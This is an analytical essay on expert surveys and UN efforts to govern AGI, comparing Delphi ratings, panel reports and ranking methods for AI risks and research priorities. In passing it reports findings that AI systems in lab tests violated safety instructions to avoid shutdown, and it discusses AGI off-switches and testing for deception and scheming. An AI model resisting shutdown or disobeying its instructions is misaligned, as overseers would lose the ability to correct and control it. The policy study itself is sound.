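Fifty-seven percent of the panel gave a 9 or 10 to requiring developers to prove an AGI safe before the UN certifies a national licence, and 50% gave a 9 or 10 to requiring proof that it is aligned with agreed international values. One panellist considered proof of safety essential but thought "safety" was too vague. This panellist said governments should first define a few acts an AGI must not commit, such as copying itself or advising terrorists on biological weapons, and then require formal proof that it will not commit them. Another doubted that anything could count as proof of alignment, since people cannot prove it even to one another. A third argued that outsiders can judge only what an AGI does, because they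 cannot tell what an idea means inside another mind.

Forbidden acts are the best answer to this objection because they at least specify what a developer has to prove. But nobody yet knows how to prove it for systems like today's. In July 2026 the United Nations scientific panel on AI reported that there was no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow their instructions, and that evidence of violations was growing.

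Enforcement drew the most scepticism. Panellists pointed out that international controls had struggled with land mines, drugs and nuclear proliferation, all of which involve objects that inspectors can see. AGI would be harder to inspect. People can already develop AI systems on powerful home computers, and one panellist expected the same to become true of AGI. Another thought that intercepting chips and electricity going to serious repeat offenders, a proposal that got 38%, would require a major expansion of international policing. Several wanted the UN to persuade countries instead.

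A more practical suggestion was to give developers who volunteer for monitoring early access to the best chips and research. This might persuade the largest laboratories to accept monitoring while they still need such chips. It would do little about military programmes, which the survey had excluded. One panellist noted that asking an agency for nonmilitary AGI to prevent an arms race is contradictory, yet 66% gave that proposal a top rating.

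Defenders of user logs compared them to flight recorders, which made it much easier for investigators to find out why a plane had crashed. Critics said that logs would invade users' privacy, and asked who would keep them and who would receive the data. The comparison supports a narrower rule than the one the project proposed. A flight recorder monitors the aircraft and its crew, not its passengers, so a log of the AGI's own decisions, kept by its operator, would serve the same purpose without requiring logs from every user.

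Even the off-switch had critics, who warned that suddenly turning off an AGI that helped to run a hospital could kill patients, and that attackers might use the switch themselves. One panellist suggested switching off parts of the system separately. These risks are good reasons to control who can use the switch, but they do not justify letting the AGI disable it. The survey also did not specify which violations would require a shutdown. Glenn's slides of May 2026 quote one answer from the head of Microsoft AI, who would shut down a system that could, without human involvement, improve itself by rewriting its code, set its own goals, acquire resources, and act autonomously.

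Some popular proposals were poorly thought out. Sixty percent of the panel gave the top rating to the proposal that AGIs respect Asimov's three laws of robotics, the fictional rules that a robot must not harm people, must obey them and must protect itself, in that order of priority. One panellist pointed out that Isaac Asimov wrote stories about how badly these laws work. The proposal scored higher than the one on proof of safety.

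One panellist wanted to keep AGI in a controlled environment where it could not modify its code and could only suggest improvements for developers to consider. This may be the safest design proposed, but the rules might not cover it because the project's definition of AGI requires self-editing.

### The five models of global governance

The panel also rated the effectiveness of five models of global governance on a five-point scale from "very high" to "very low". The project's percentages for these models combine the top two ratings, so they are not comparable with the shares of 9s and 10s.

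| Model | Very high or high | Low or very low | People who rated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body run jointly by governments, companies, academics and others, with narrow AI systems carrying out its rules and reporting back | 51% | 20% | 179 |
| A UN AGI agency that shares some functions with the UN's telecommunications and development agencies and the World Trade Organization | 47% | 24% | 184 |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns, developed by many organisations | 45% | 25% | 187 |
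| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres, with equal access for treaty members | 42% | 36% | 180 |
| A UN AI agency with one division for narrow AI and another for AGI | 41% | 26% | 190 |

The ten-point spread is weak evidence for ranking the models. The project added rounded percentages, and the actual counts put the first model at 50.3%, or 90 people out of 179. If one of them had chosen "50/50" instead, the model would not have had a majority. The last model had 78 supporters, only 12 fewer. If the raters had been a random sample of a much larger group of experts, the standard error of a share $p$ among $n$ people would be $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about 3.7 percentage points when $p = 0.5$ and $n = 180$. Chance alone could then move each figure by about seven points either way. This is only a rough guide, because the raters were not a random sample and many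 of the same people must have rated all five models, but it still shows that the order could easily have been different.

Opposition varied more than support across the proposals. The proposal to put chips in supervised centres had almost as many supporters as the two-division agency but far more opponents. Some thought it would remove the profits that pay for AI development, and others thought it would give hackers one very attractive target. Several said it was too late because powerful hardware was already widespread.

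The models are not really alternatives either, because the split into two divisions is a detail of how an agency is organised and could fit inside the model in which a UN agency shares its functions. Panellists objected that nobody could tell which division was responsible for a borderline system. SingularityNET, Goertzel's company, is given as an example of the decentralised model. One panellist wrote of this model, "It will be chaos... but so is the internet," and some who rated it may have been predicting that AGI would develop this way, whether or not they wanted it to.

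Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* accurately described the joint body with narrow AI as the study's top-rated system, but readers could easily take that for a clear preference.

The panellists' own suggestions were often more concrete. One wanted to copy civil aviation, in which countries license pilots and mechanics and inspect aircraft under internationally coordinated rules. Another preferred the system for medicines, in which a company must test its product and report the results before selling it, and regulators can later withdraw the licence. Both systems rely mainly on national authorities, which may partly answer the objection that the UN cannot enforce anything. They also depend on trusted tests, which do not yet exist for AGI.

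### Recommendations that do not follow the ratings

The report opens with a summary of recommendations for developers, governments, the UN and users, which includes all five of the lowest-scoring proposals. It recommends that developers give an AGI a compassionate capability and connect it to governments for real-time audit, and that users keep logs. The first recommendation for the UN is to learn from weapons treaties, the proposal that scored lowest of all. Only the proposal for embedded UN software is softened, with the word "consider".

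The summary omits three of the four proposals about switching an AGI off, including the one that ranked first in the whole survey. The fourth becomes a recommendation that an AGI must not operate its own power switch or another AGI's "without some predetermined procedure", an exception the panel never rated. Another recommendation is that the AGI pause itself after an unexpected act. A developer could follow both recommendations and still build an AGI that people cannot turn off. These changes are probably an editing mistake.

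The summary gives percentages for the five models but not for the 41 proposals, so readers cannot tell a proposal that scored 73% from one that scored 28%. It also states that most of the panel agreed that AGI governance must be both global and national, with businesses, academics and others taking part throughout, but the panel never rated that statement.

The project can reasonably reply that it called the 41 items "potential" requirements and meant to give decision-makers a full set of options. An unpopular idea may still be good, and a Policy Delphi should report it. That supports publishing the full list with its scores, but it doesn't support calling the items recommendations.

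### The scenarios and the book

For Phase 3, five authors wrote scenarios of AGI governance up to 2035, ranging from failure to success. According to the Millennium Project, they are Goertzel, Glenn, David Wood, the futurist Jose Cordeiro, and Mariana Todorova, who represents Bulgaria on AI at UNESCO. Unlike separate ratings, scenarios can show what happens if, for example, a licensing system starts two years after the first AGI, but they do not show how likely any of these futures is. The project described the scenarios as still in peer review, and in 2026 it published a volume covering all three phases.

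Glenn's book *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, published in August 2025, reprints the material from the Millennium Project's first two phases. It adds his conclusions and a scenario for 2050 in which AGI lets people devote themselves to self-development. It has no separate chapter on which values should come first, a question to which the leaders had given seven very different answers. In the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Glenn notes that he also had Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, answer the 22 questions for comparison.

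In that article, Glenn puts AI agents and general-purpose AI in a grey area between narrow AI and AGI. The Delphi report had classed generative AI as narrow. If the panel had rated the proposals with the newer classification in mind, some members might have thought they covered products already on sale.

### The Council of Presidents' panel

In September 2024, 230 political, business and academic leaders asked the President of the UN General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI. Their letter, published as the Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), also proposed that a "committee of the willing" draft a UN convention on AI, as a possible first step towards a specialised agency.

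Glenn soon found another route to the United Nations through the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, an association of the Assembly's former presidents. In *Governance of the transition to AGI* (2025), a post on his blog dw2, Wood compares the Council to Britain's House of Lords. The comparison overstates the Council's power, because the Lords can delay legislation while the Council has no vote in the Assembly. The Council invited Glenn to speak in Seoul in autumn 2024, as Glenn (2024) recounts in *Mini Trip Report Korea*. It called for a panel of AGI experts in its Seoul Declaration and asked Glenn to form and chair the panel.

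Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the leaders from Phase 1, joined the panel. So did Todorova, the Chinese governance scholar Lan Xue, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, and three others. The panel met online from January 2025 and reported to the Council in Bratislava that April. Slovakia then sent the Council's declaration from that meeting to the UN Secretary-General, as the UN General Assembly's *Letter dated 22 April 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025) records. In May the Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) announced that the report had been published and submitted to the Assembly's President.

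The report defines AGI in several ways, and its Dutch edition, *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), shows where each definition appears. The summary describes systems that equal or surpass human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks, while the introduction requires them to match or exceed human performance in most cognitive tasks. A system could meet the summary's definition long before it met the introduction's. The panel's terms of reference use the Millennium Project's definition, which includes learning, self-editing and autonomy, and state that most AGI experts agree on it. That is hard to believe, since Morris, Hendrycks, Chen and their respective colleagues all define AGI without self-editing.

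The report identifies six dangers if governments do nothing: irreversible loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, concentrated power, threats to human existence, and the loss of AGI's benefits. It recommends a General Assembly session devoted to AGI, which would consider:

- a global observatory to track progress towards AGI and warn governments early;
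- international certification of secure and trustworthy AGI;
- a UN framework convention that sets risk tiers, with stricter measures for riskier systems, and limits that developers must not cross;
- a study of whether a UN agency for AGI is feasible.

The panel's terms of reference had already described a special session as probably the fastest and cheapest way to start a global conversation, so the panel's main recommendation was nearly settled before it met. The report's paragraph on certification repeats an earlier sentence about the need for robust governance instead of describing certification. Glenn's 2026 slides add that certifiers would verify an AGI's alignment with human values and check that it does not deceive people, but the Delphi panellists had objected that nobody knows what would prove this.

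Little in the panel's four proposals depends on the Delphi ratings. The convention corresponds to a proposal that 57% had rated 9 or 10, and the observatory's early warnings resemble the plan to watch for signs of superintelligence, which got 59%. But the top-ranked model, in which narrow AI systems carry out the rules, is absent. The Delphi assumed there would be a UN agency, whereas the panel asked only for a study of one, which is more sensible given how many Delphi panellists doubted that an agency could work. The panel's report mentions the Delphi only in Glenn's biography. The report's authority comes from the panel's members, and the Delphi mainly helped Glenn get heard.

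Governments have not yet acted on the proposals. In *Mini Trip Report*, Glenn (2025) describes discussing how to carry them out with members of the Council during the General Assembly's meetings in September 2025. Another open letter, issued through the Club of Rome, a think tank, also called for a special session, and Fucsko (2026), in *A Necessary Precaution*, made the case for it. In May 2026, Glenn's slides still listed the request for a session as something to be done, along with a treaty draft and model national laws for licensing AGI.

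### What the United Nations created instead

The UN's own AI bodies have a different origin. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, adopted less than two weeks after the open letter appeared, member states decided to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting on AI governance. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set out the details in August 2025, three months after the AGI panel published its report.

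| | Council of Presidents' AGI panel | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who set it up | Former Assembly presidents | The General Assembly |
| Members | 9 | 40, serving three years |
| Subject | Future AGI | AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, outside the military |
| Can it recommend policies? | Yes | No; its reports must be "non-prescriptive" |
| Work so far | One report, in 2025 | A preliminary report, in July 2026 |

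The Secretary-General recommends the panel's members and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. When the Assembly made the appointments, China asked the panel to treat help for countries with less AI capacity as a "core issue", and Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

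Fair Observer's *The UN's New AI Panel* compared the panel to an abacus and urged the Secretary-General to make AGI its main focus. In the comment on the missing AGI working group quoted in Glenn's slides, Bengio also said that resistance to discussing more hypothetical risks came from ordinary academics as well as from members with ties to industry.

The United Nations panel's preliminary report of July 2026 mentions AGI only in passing, as one of the things people now mean by "AI". But it covers much of what worried the Delphi panellists. The panel found that we lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that AI systems in laboratory tests had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. This evidence is directly relevant to the Delphi's top-rated proposal, and governments can use it without first agreeing on what AGI is.

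The critics have a stronger case about the panel's plans. The panel intends to publish briefs on subjects including the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work, but none of the subjects it has named is AGI or loss of control. The Assembly's resolution lets the panel create working groups as needed, so its members could start one on AGI without asking the Assembly. The panel has also offered to take on new tasks from member states.

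The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It brings together governments, companies and civil society to compare approaches, but the resolution gives it no power to negotiate a treaty. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that the panel presented its findings and participants discussed them under four themes. An official at the opening session announced thousands of participants and 1,600 written contributions, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*.

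By late 2026 the Dialogue had met once. Its next meeting will be in New York in May 2027 and will draw on the panel's next annual report, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. The meeting's co-chairs must hold talks among governments to agree on priority areas for international AI governance. The results will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when member states may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. A government that wanted the UN to take up AGI could raise it in those talks without waiting for a special session.

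## How issues are ranked

The Millennium Project ranked its 41 proposals by how many panellists scored each one 9 or 10. Other panels average the scores, have panellists rank the items, or ask them to pick a few. The same opinions can produce different rankings under different rules, so a claim that experts consider something "the top priority" means little unless the organisers explain their ranking method.

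### Five ranking rules

The simplest rule is the mean rating, which is the sum of an item's scores divided by the number of people who scored it. The share of top ratings is the proportion of raters who gave the item one of the highest scores. In a forced ranking, each panellist puts all the items in order without ties, and the organiser averages each item's positions. "Pick three" asks each panellist to choose the three items that matter most, and the item with the most votes ranks first.

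Suppose ten panellists rate two proposals out of 10. Five give proposal A a 10 and five give it a 4. All ten give proposal B an 8.

| Rule | Proposal A | Proposal B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 7 | 8 | B |
| Share of 9s and 10s | 50% | 0% | A |
| Forced ranking | First for five people | First for five people | Tie |

An organiser drafting a treaty for many states to sign should prefer B, because nobody objects to it. Someone looking for an idea with committed supporters should look at A. Publishing only the share of top ratings would hide that half the panel disliked A, and would make B look worthless although everyone thought it was good.

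The mean has weaknesses too. Some people never give more than an 8, which lowers the mean for whichever items they rate. A forced ranking avoids this because everyone uses the same positions, but it does not record how strongly panellists feel. A panellist who thinks two issues are almost equally important still has to put one above the other, and that gap counts as much as any other between neighbouring ranks. Asking panellists to pick three issues is quick, but it gives almost no information about the rest of the list, and two similar issues can split their supporters and both finish low.

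The last rule is for risks, whose consequences are uncertain. Each panellist spreads 100 points over several levels of harm to show how likely each level is. If $p_k$ is the share of points on level $k$, with levels from 1 to 5, the expected severity is

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k$$

A panellist who is certain of level 3 and a panellist who puts half the points on level 1 and half on level 5 both have $S = 3$, although the second thinks there is a 50% chance of disaster. An organiser who uses this rule should therefore also report $p_5$, the probability of the worst level.

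### Twenty-four risks and the chance of catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues ranked the 24 categories of the AI Risk Repository by expected severity. They surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

The five levels were negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. A substantial harm might be up to 99 deaths, and a severe one up to a million. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm that is hard to quantify, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts considered the five years to 2030 under two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective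 efforts to reduce the risks.

These five risks had the highest expected severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Expected severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
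| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead. It ties with dangerous capabilities on expected severity, but the experts thought it about five percentage points less likely to end in catastrophe. Since the averages match, they must also have thought milder outcomes less likely and serious damage short of catastrophe more likely. The intervals overlap, so these differences are uncertain.

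Ranking by the chance of catastrophe moves power centralisation above competitive dynamics. It also moves the risk of AI systems pursuing goals in conflict with people's, at about 17%, above false information. The conflicting-goals risk is missing from the table because its expected severity was lower. The expected-severity rule counts the step from severe to catastrophic as one point, the same as the step from negligible to minor, although the number of deaths could be thousands of times greater. The second column of figures is therefore better for someone who cares mainly about preventing extreme disasters.

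The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least $1 - 0.9^{18}$, or about 85%. However, some of the categories overlap, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for a combined probability.

There are other reasons to be careful with the 10% figure. The top level covers both a $100 billion loss, which the world economy could absorb, and the end of humanity. In a trial run, experts had said that a $10 billion threshold was too low, and the organisers raised it without adjusting the level below, so a $50 billion loss fits nowhere on the scale. They concede that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line. They also chose panellists for their knowledge of AI risks over people with a record of accurate forecasts,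 and specialists often give higher probabilities for extreme events. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but their threshold was about 800 million deaths, so the different definition could explain most of the gap.

Under pragmatic mitigations, the expected severity of every risk fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. Five risks still had a chance of catastrophe above 10%, namely dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), power centralisation (11%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics, the race between developers, fell from 16.6% to 7%. A government choosing where its efforts would achieve most might therefore start with that race, even though other risks would then be larger.

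That inference is shaky, however. Saeri and colleagues point out that the experts may have thought some risks easier to reduce, known of work already under way, or had more room to lower the high numbers. The organisers also kept the description of the second scenario brief, because they worried that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would influence the answers. As a result, one expert may have pictured a few voluntary standards while another pictured a licensing agency.

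The panel gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, which is hard to believe for some of them. Panelists had to spread 100 points over five boxes and may have left a few in the last one, catastrophe, out of caution. If most of them did this, every risk would have a minimum of roughly this size.

### What the same experts picked

At the end of the survey, all 272 experts saw the whole list of 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues decided against asking for a full ranking because ordering that many is tiring and the lower positions would mostly be noise.

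Experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of them), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). Agreement was weak. If every expert had picked three risks at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk.

Only three of the five most severe risks are among these five. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked 8th as a concern but 20th by severity. The organisers suggest that the experts may have been influenced by risks that get a lot of attention outside their own field, or may have cared about harms that the severity scale missed. Both seem likely. Emotional dependence on a chatbot, for example, is a real harm, but it is hard to place on a scale that runs from minor injuries to a million deaths. Also, only specialists rated the severity of each risk, while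 everyone could pick it as a concern.

The choice of categories also affected the ranking. "Disinformation and influence" covers people who use AI for propaganda, and "loss of consensus reality" covers personalised misinformation that leaves people without shared facts, so an expert worried about AI's effect on public debate might have picked either. If the organisers had merged the two, between 22.1% and 43.7% of the panel would have chosen the combined risk, depending on how many people had picked both. The combined risk would have ranked first if more than 26.8% had chosen it.

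### Who is exposed and who should act

The experts also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable seven kinds of actor were to each risk and how responsible each actor was for dealing with it. They rated two groups as most vulnerable, with medians of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk: AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as people whose employers use AI to make decisions about them. They rated companies that provide chips, data centres and data as least vulnerable, with a median of 2 for most risks.

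The responsibility ratings were almost the reverse. On most risks, the panel gave 4 or 5 to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies). Affected stakeholders mostly got 2 or 3. The usual argument was that developers choose the design and default settings, so they can prevent a problem before it reaches millions of people. One expert disagreed, comparing general-purpose AI to a knife and arguing that if the law blames the manufacturer for every stabbing, the manufacturer will sell only blunt knives. The comparison works best for harms that need a determined user and is much weaker when a system deceives a user who has done nothing wrong.

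Saeri and colleagues' definition of responsibility combines three ideas: who ought to act, who has the skills to act, and whose actions contribute to the harm. A rating of 5 for governments could mean any of these. The organisers recognise this and add that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, so more evidence would not settle them. Disagreements about vulnerability are mostly factual.

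The panel agreed most often on extreme ratings. By the strict consensus rule described earlier, it agreed on 81% of the cases in which the median vulnerability was 5, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. The experts also rated 14 sectors of the economy and judged information, finance and national security the most exposed.

Saeri and colleagues rank risks by perceived danger. They say they did not ask which measures work, what they would cost or how easy each risk would be to reduce. A government could therefore agree with every number in the ranking and still not know whether to pay for laboratory inspections or cybersecurity.

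### What is desirable and what is likely

Ojanen and colleagues came closer to that question with their panel of 29 European policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and a few people from industry. In the first round of their Policy Delphi, in spring 2024, respondents rated how probable and how desirable various developments were, each from 1 to 5. The last column below shows the average desirability rating minus the average probability rating.

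| Development | Probability | Desirability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong global AI governance by 2030 | 2.91 | 4.38 | 1.47 |
| New EU mechanisms for citizen participation, such as citizen panels | 2.82 | 4.14 | 1.32 |
| Public digital infrastructure and open-source AI at the core of EU success | 3.09 | 3.95 | 0.86 |
| A European AI Office with real enforcement power | 3.23 | 3.91 | 0.68 |
| Severe safety restrictions on ever-larger models | 2.68 | 3.33 | 0.65 |

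Ojanen and colleagues call this a "desirability-probability gap" and conclude that experts considered the most desirable policies among the least feasible. The gap is real, but the conclusion is slightly too strong, because the probability ratings are all close to 3, the middle of the scale, and the least likely policy in the table is also the least desired. The answers mainly show that the panel had firm views about what it wanted and was unsure whether any of it would happen.

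Separate scores are still far more informative than the single score the Millennium Project asked for, because an official can see that lack of support is not the obstacle and look for what is.

The priority given to citizen participation also depended on the format of the question. Respondents rated it highly desirable on the five-point scale, but it came last when they had to rank five aspects of AI governance. When they chose and ranked the three most important gaps in the EU's approach, 10 of the 22 respondents included the lack of ways for citizens to take part, and only the concentration of power in large American companies did better.

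Last place in the forced ranking means less than it seems to, because the totals were close. With 21 complete answers and an average position of 3, an item would score $21 \times 3 = 63$ if the panel had no overall preference about it. The totals ranged only from 59 for transparency, fairness and trustworthiness, which ranked first, to 66 for citizen participation, which ranked last. They support the complaint that many options seemed equally important, which led the organisers to drop ranking questions from the second round. Ojanen and colleagues also left one of the first round's rating questions out of their analysis, because some people had read it as a ranking and used each number only once.

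In the second round, 18 respondents rated six ways of keeping EU rules on AI up to date as the technology changes. The highest possible total was 90.

| Measure | Total score | Share giving the top rating |
|---|---|---|
| Enough resources for the authorities that enforce the rules | 80 | 67% |
| Updating the law through secondary rules | 71 | 28% |
| A definition of AI that does not depend on particular technologies | 65 | 33% |
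| Stricter rules for riskier uses | 65 | 17% |
| Standards written with industry | 64 | 22% |
| "Sandboxes", where companies test products under a regulator's supervision | 61 | 11% |

Enforcement ranks first by both total score and share of top ratings. The technology-neutral definition ranks third by total score and second by share of top ratings, because it divided the panel more than any other issue. A third of respondents thought it very important, and 11% thought it not important at all. One called it a possible "red herring", and another noted that courts can already interpret a law in light of its purpose when the technology changes.

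This panel finding suggests that drafters searching for a good legal definition of AGI may be spending their effort in the wrong place. A well-funded regulator can cope with a mediocre definition by issuing guidance and asking for amendments, but even a perfect definition is useless if nobody has the staff to investigate. Respondents pointed to the EU's data protection law, which they thought the authorities had enforced weakly against products such as ChatGPT.

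The comparison has limits. The EU's definition of AI systems covers thousands of ordinary products, so an error at its boundary rarely matters much. A treaty banning AGI would depend much more on its definition, because a company whose work fell under it would have to stop. The panel was also asked only about keeping the law current. Because it included so few industry respondents, it may have trusted regulators more than a balanced panel would.

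### Rankings of remedies and research

Three years before the 272-expert study, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues ranked remedies directly in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). In April and May 2023, they asked 51 experts how much they agreed, on a scale from −2 to 2, with 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. They defined an AGI lab by its stated goal of building AGI, and included companies such as Meta that did similar research. They didn't have to decide whether any system was AGI, because anyone can look up what a company says it is trying to build.

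On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each practice. Of the 51, 47 strongly agreed that labs should assess a model's risks before deploying it, 44 strongly supported tests for dangerous capabilities, and 43 strongly supported independent audits. The least popular practice was notifying other labs before deploying a powerful model, but its average rating was still positive (0.4).

Such high agreement makes for a poor ranking. The gap in strong agreement between the top practice and independent audits is only four people. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised the scores, and consider this useful because broad support gives standard-setters somewhere to start. But respondents didn't have to choose between practices, for example by saying whether a lab with limited staff should do audits or security first. A regulator would have learned more from a question of that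 kind.

The ranking rule also changes the order lower down the list, as it did with proposals A and B, though less sharply. One statement said labs should not release powerful models for anyone to download unless they could show it was sufficiently safe. Another said labs should check customers' identities before giving them access to powerful models. The limit on open release ranked higher by the share who strongly agreed (57% to 45%), but identity checks ranked higher by mean score (1.35 to 1.25), because nobody disagreed with them and seven people disagreed with the limit on open release.

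How a survey handles "I don't know" answers also affects the ranking. Schuett and colleagues left these answers out of the means but counted them in the percentages. Thirteen of the 51 respondents answered "I don't know" on enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for handling risks. Strong agreement was 27% among all respondents and 37% among those who gave an opinion.

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) accounted for cost by asking what extra funding would achieve. For the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, they surveyed 53 specialists between December 2024 and March 2025 about 105 areas of technical research on making AI reliable and secure. Respondents used five-point scales to rate how much they agreed with two statements about each area they knew. For importance, the statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the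 risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, it was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gave each area a "promise" score of up to 25.

| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
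| Testing for help with weapons of mass destruction | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Securing the software supply chain | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 13.71 |
| Controlling access to AI systems | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

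The top-ranked area's position depends on ratings from only three people. If one of them had rated its importance 4 instead of 5, its score would have dropped to 19.83 and it would have ranked third. The result for hidden abilities, which had 16 raters, deserves more trust than the four above it, and the result for monitoring agents does too, to a lesser extent. O'Brien and colleagues describe their findings as directional and left out 29 areas that had too few ratings. They also required an average of at least 4 on both scales for their list of the 15 most promising areas, but two areas on the published list fall below that on tractability.

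The general pattern is more reliable than the exact order. Tests and monitoring ranked high, while theoretical work on how machine learning operates ranked low. Security engineering scored high on importance and low on tractability. Access control was rated as important as tests for deception but ranked far below them, because respondents doubted that $10 million would make much difference. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting several years for areas like this. A charity with $10 million and a government with $1 billion could reasonably choose different projects based on the same ratings.

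### Danger, tractability and neglect

A ranking by danger shows which issues are most worrying, but someone deciding where to add money or staff also needs to know how readily each issue improves with effort (its tractability) and how little effort it already receives (its neglect). Neglect matters because the first people to work on a problem usually find the easiest improvements.

Suppose each doubling of spending on a problem removes a share $t$ of the harm $H$ that it would cause. If current spending is $M$ and someone adds $x$, the harm prevented is

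$$B = H\,t\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{M + x}{M}\right)$$

The table applies this to three invented problems, with $10 million added to each.

| Problem | Harm ($H$) | Removed per doubling ($t$) | Current spending ($M$) | Harm prevented ($B$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 5% | $500 million | 0.14 |
| Q | 60 | 20% | $200 million | 0.84 |
| R | 30 | 10% | $10 million | 3.00 |

P is the most dangerous, Q the most tractable and R the most neglected. The extra money prevents about twenty times as much harm if spent on R as on P, although P is more than three times as dangerous. The formula is only a rough approximation, because some problems need a large sum before any progress is possible, and a small budget achieves nothing on them, however neglected they are. Securing AI companies against foreign intelligence services may be one of these problems.

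The promise score covers danger and tractability. It also partly covers neglect, because respondents judged what *additional* money would do and would presumably have rated a well-funded field lower. The score multiplies ratings, and the lowest tractability rating is 1, not 0, so a problem that money cannot help at all still has a promise score equal to its importance.

Danger still matters in a ranking, because an official considering a ban cares mainly about how bad an outcome could be. Low tractability may even strengthen the case for a ban. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a risk that is catastrophic and practically impossible to reduce could call for restrictions on deployment, a moratorium on development or preparations to live with the consequences.

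### Comparing a ranking with government attention

An organiser can estimate how neglected an issue is by counting what governments have written about it. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, September 2026) does this for the United States, using 684 federal documents about AI from January 2020 to 20 January 2026, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency guidance. A language model had already graded how thoroughly each document covered the 24 risks and 14 sectors from the expert panel. The paper measures breadth as the share of documents that mention a risk or sector, and depth as the share of those mentions that come with clear governance measures, usually a paragraph or more.

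No risk had a depth above 50%. Security vulnerabilities in AI systems had the greatest breadth, mentioned in 332 documents. The next table compares the documents with the five risks that the panel thought most likely to cause a catastrophe after mitigations.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with mitigations | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | 123 | 40 |
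| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | 112 or 160 | 48 or 62 |
| Environmental harm | 12% | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | 36 | 7 |
| Power centralisation | 11% | 21 | 1 |

The figures for weapons are uncertain because the appendix by Hung and colleagues swaps the descriptions of weapons and fraud, so it is unclear which count belongs to which issue. This does not affect the contrast in the last row, where almost a quarter of the experts picked power centralisation as a top concern, while 3% of the federal documents mention it. Hung and colleagues suggest that such questions about who gains and who loses are politically hard to agree on, which would explain the omission but not justify it.

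For sectors, they converted the panel's median vulnerability rating $v$ to a scale from 0 to 1. They then subtracted $s$, the share of the documents on a given risk that also mention the sector:

$$D = \frac{v - 1}{4} - s$$

Finance has the largest overall gap. The experts rated it extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, but in each of the seven broad groups of risks, fewer than 30% of the documents mention it. For fraud and scams, the rating is 5 and the reported share is 20%, so $D = 1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, though the mix-up between fraud and weapons could also affect this figure. Health care has the next largest gap once depth is included. Public administration appears in more than half the documents in every group, although the experts considered it less vulnerable than many other sectors. Federal agencies seem to write a good deal about their own use of AI.

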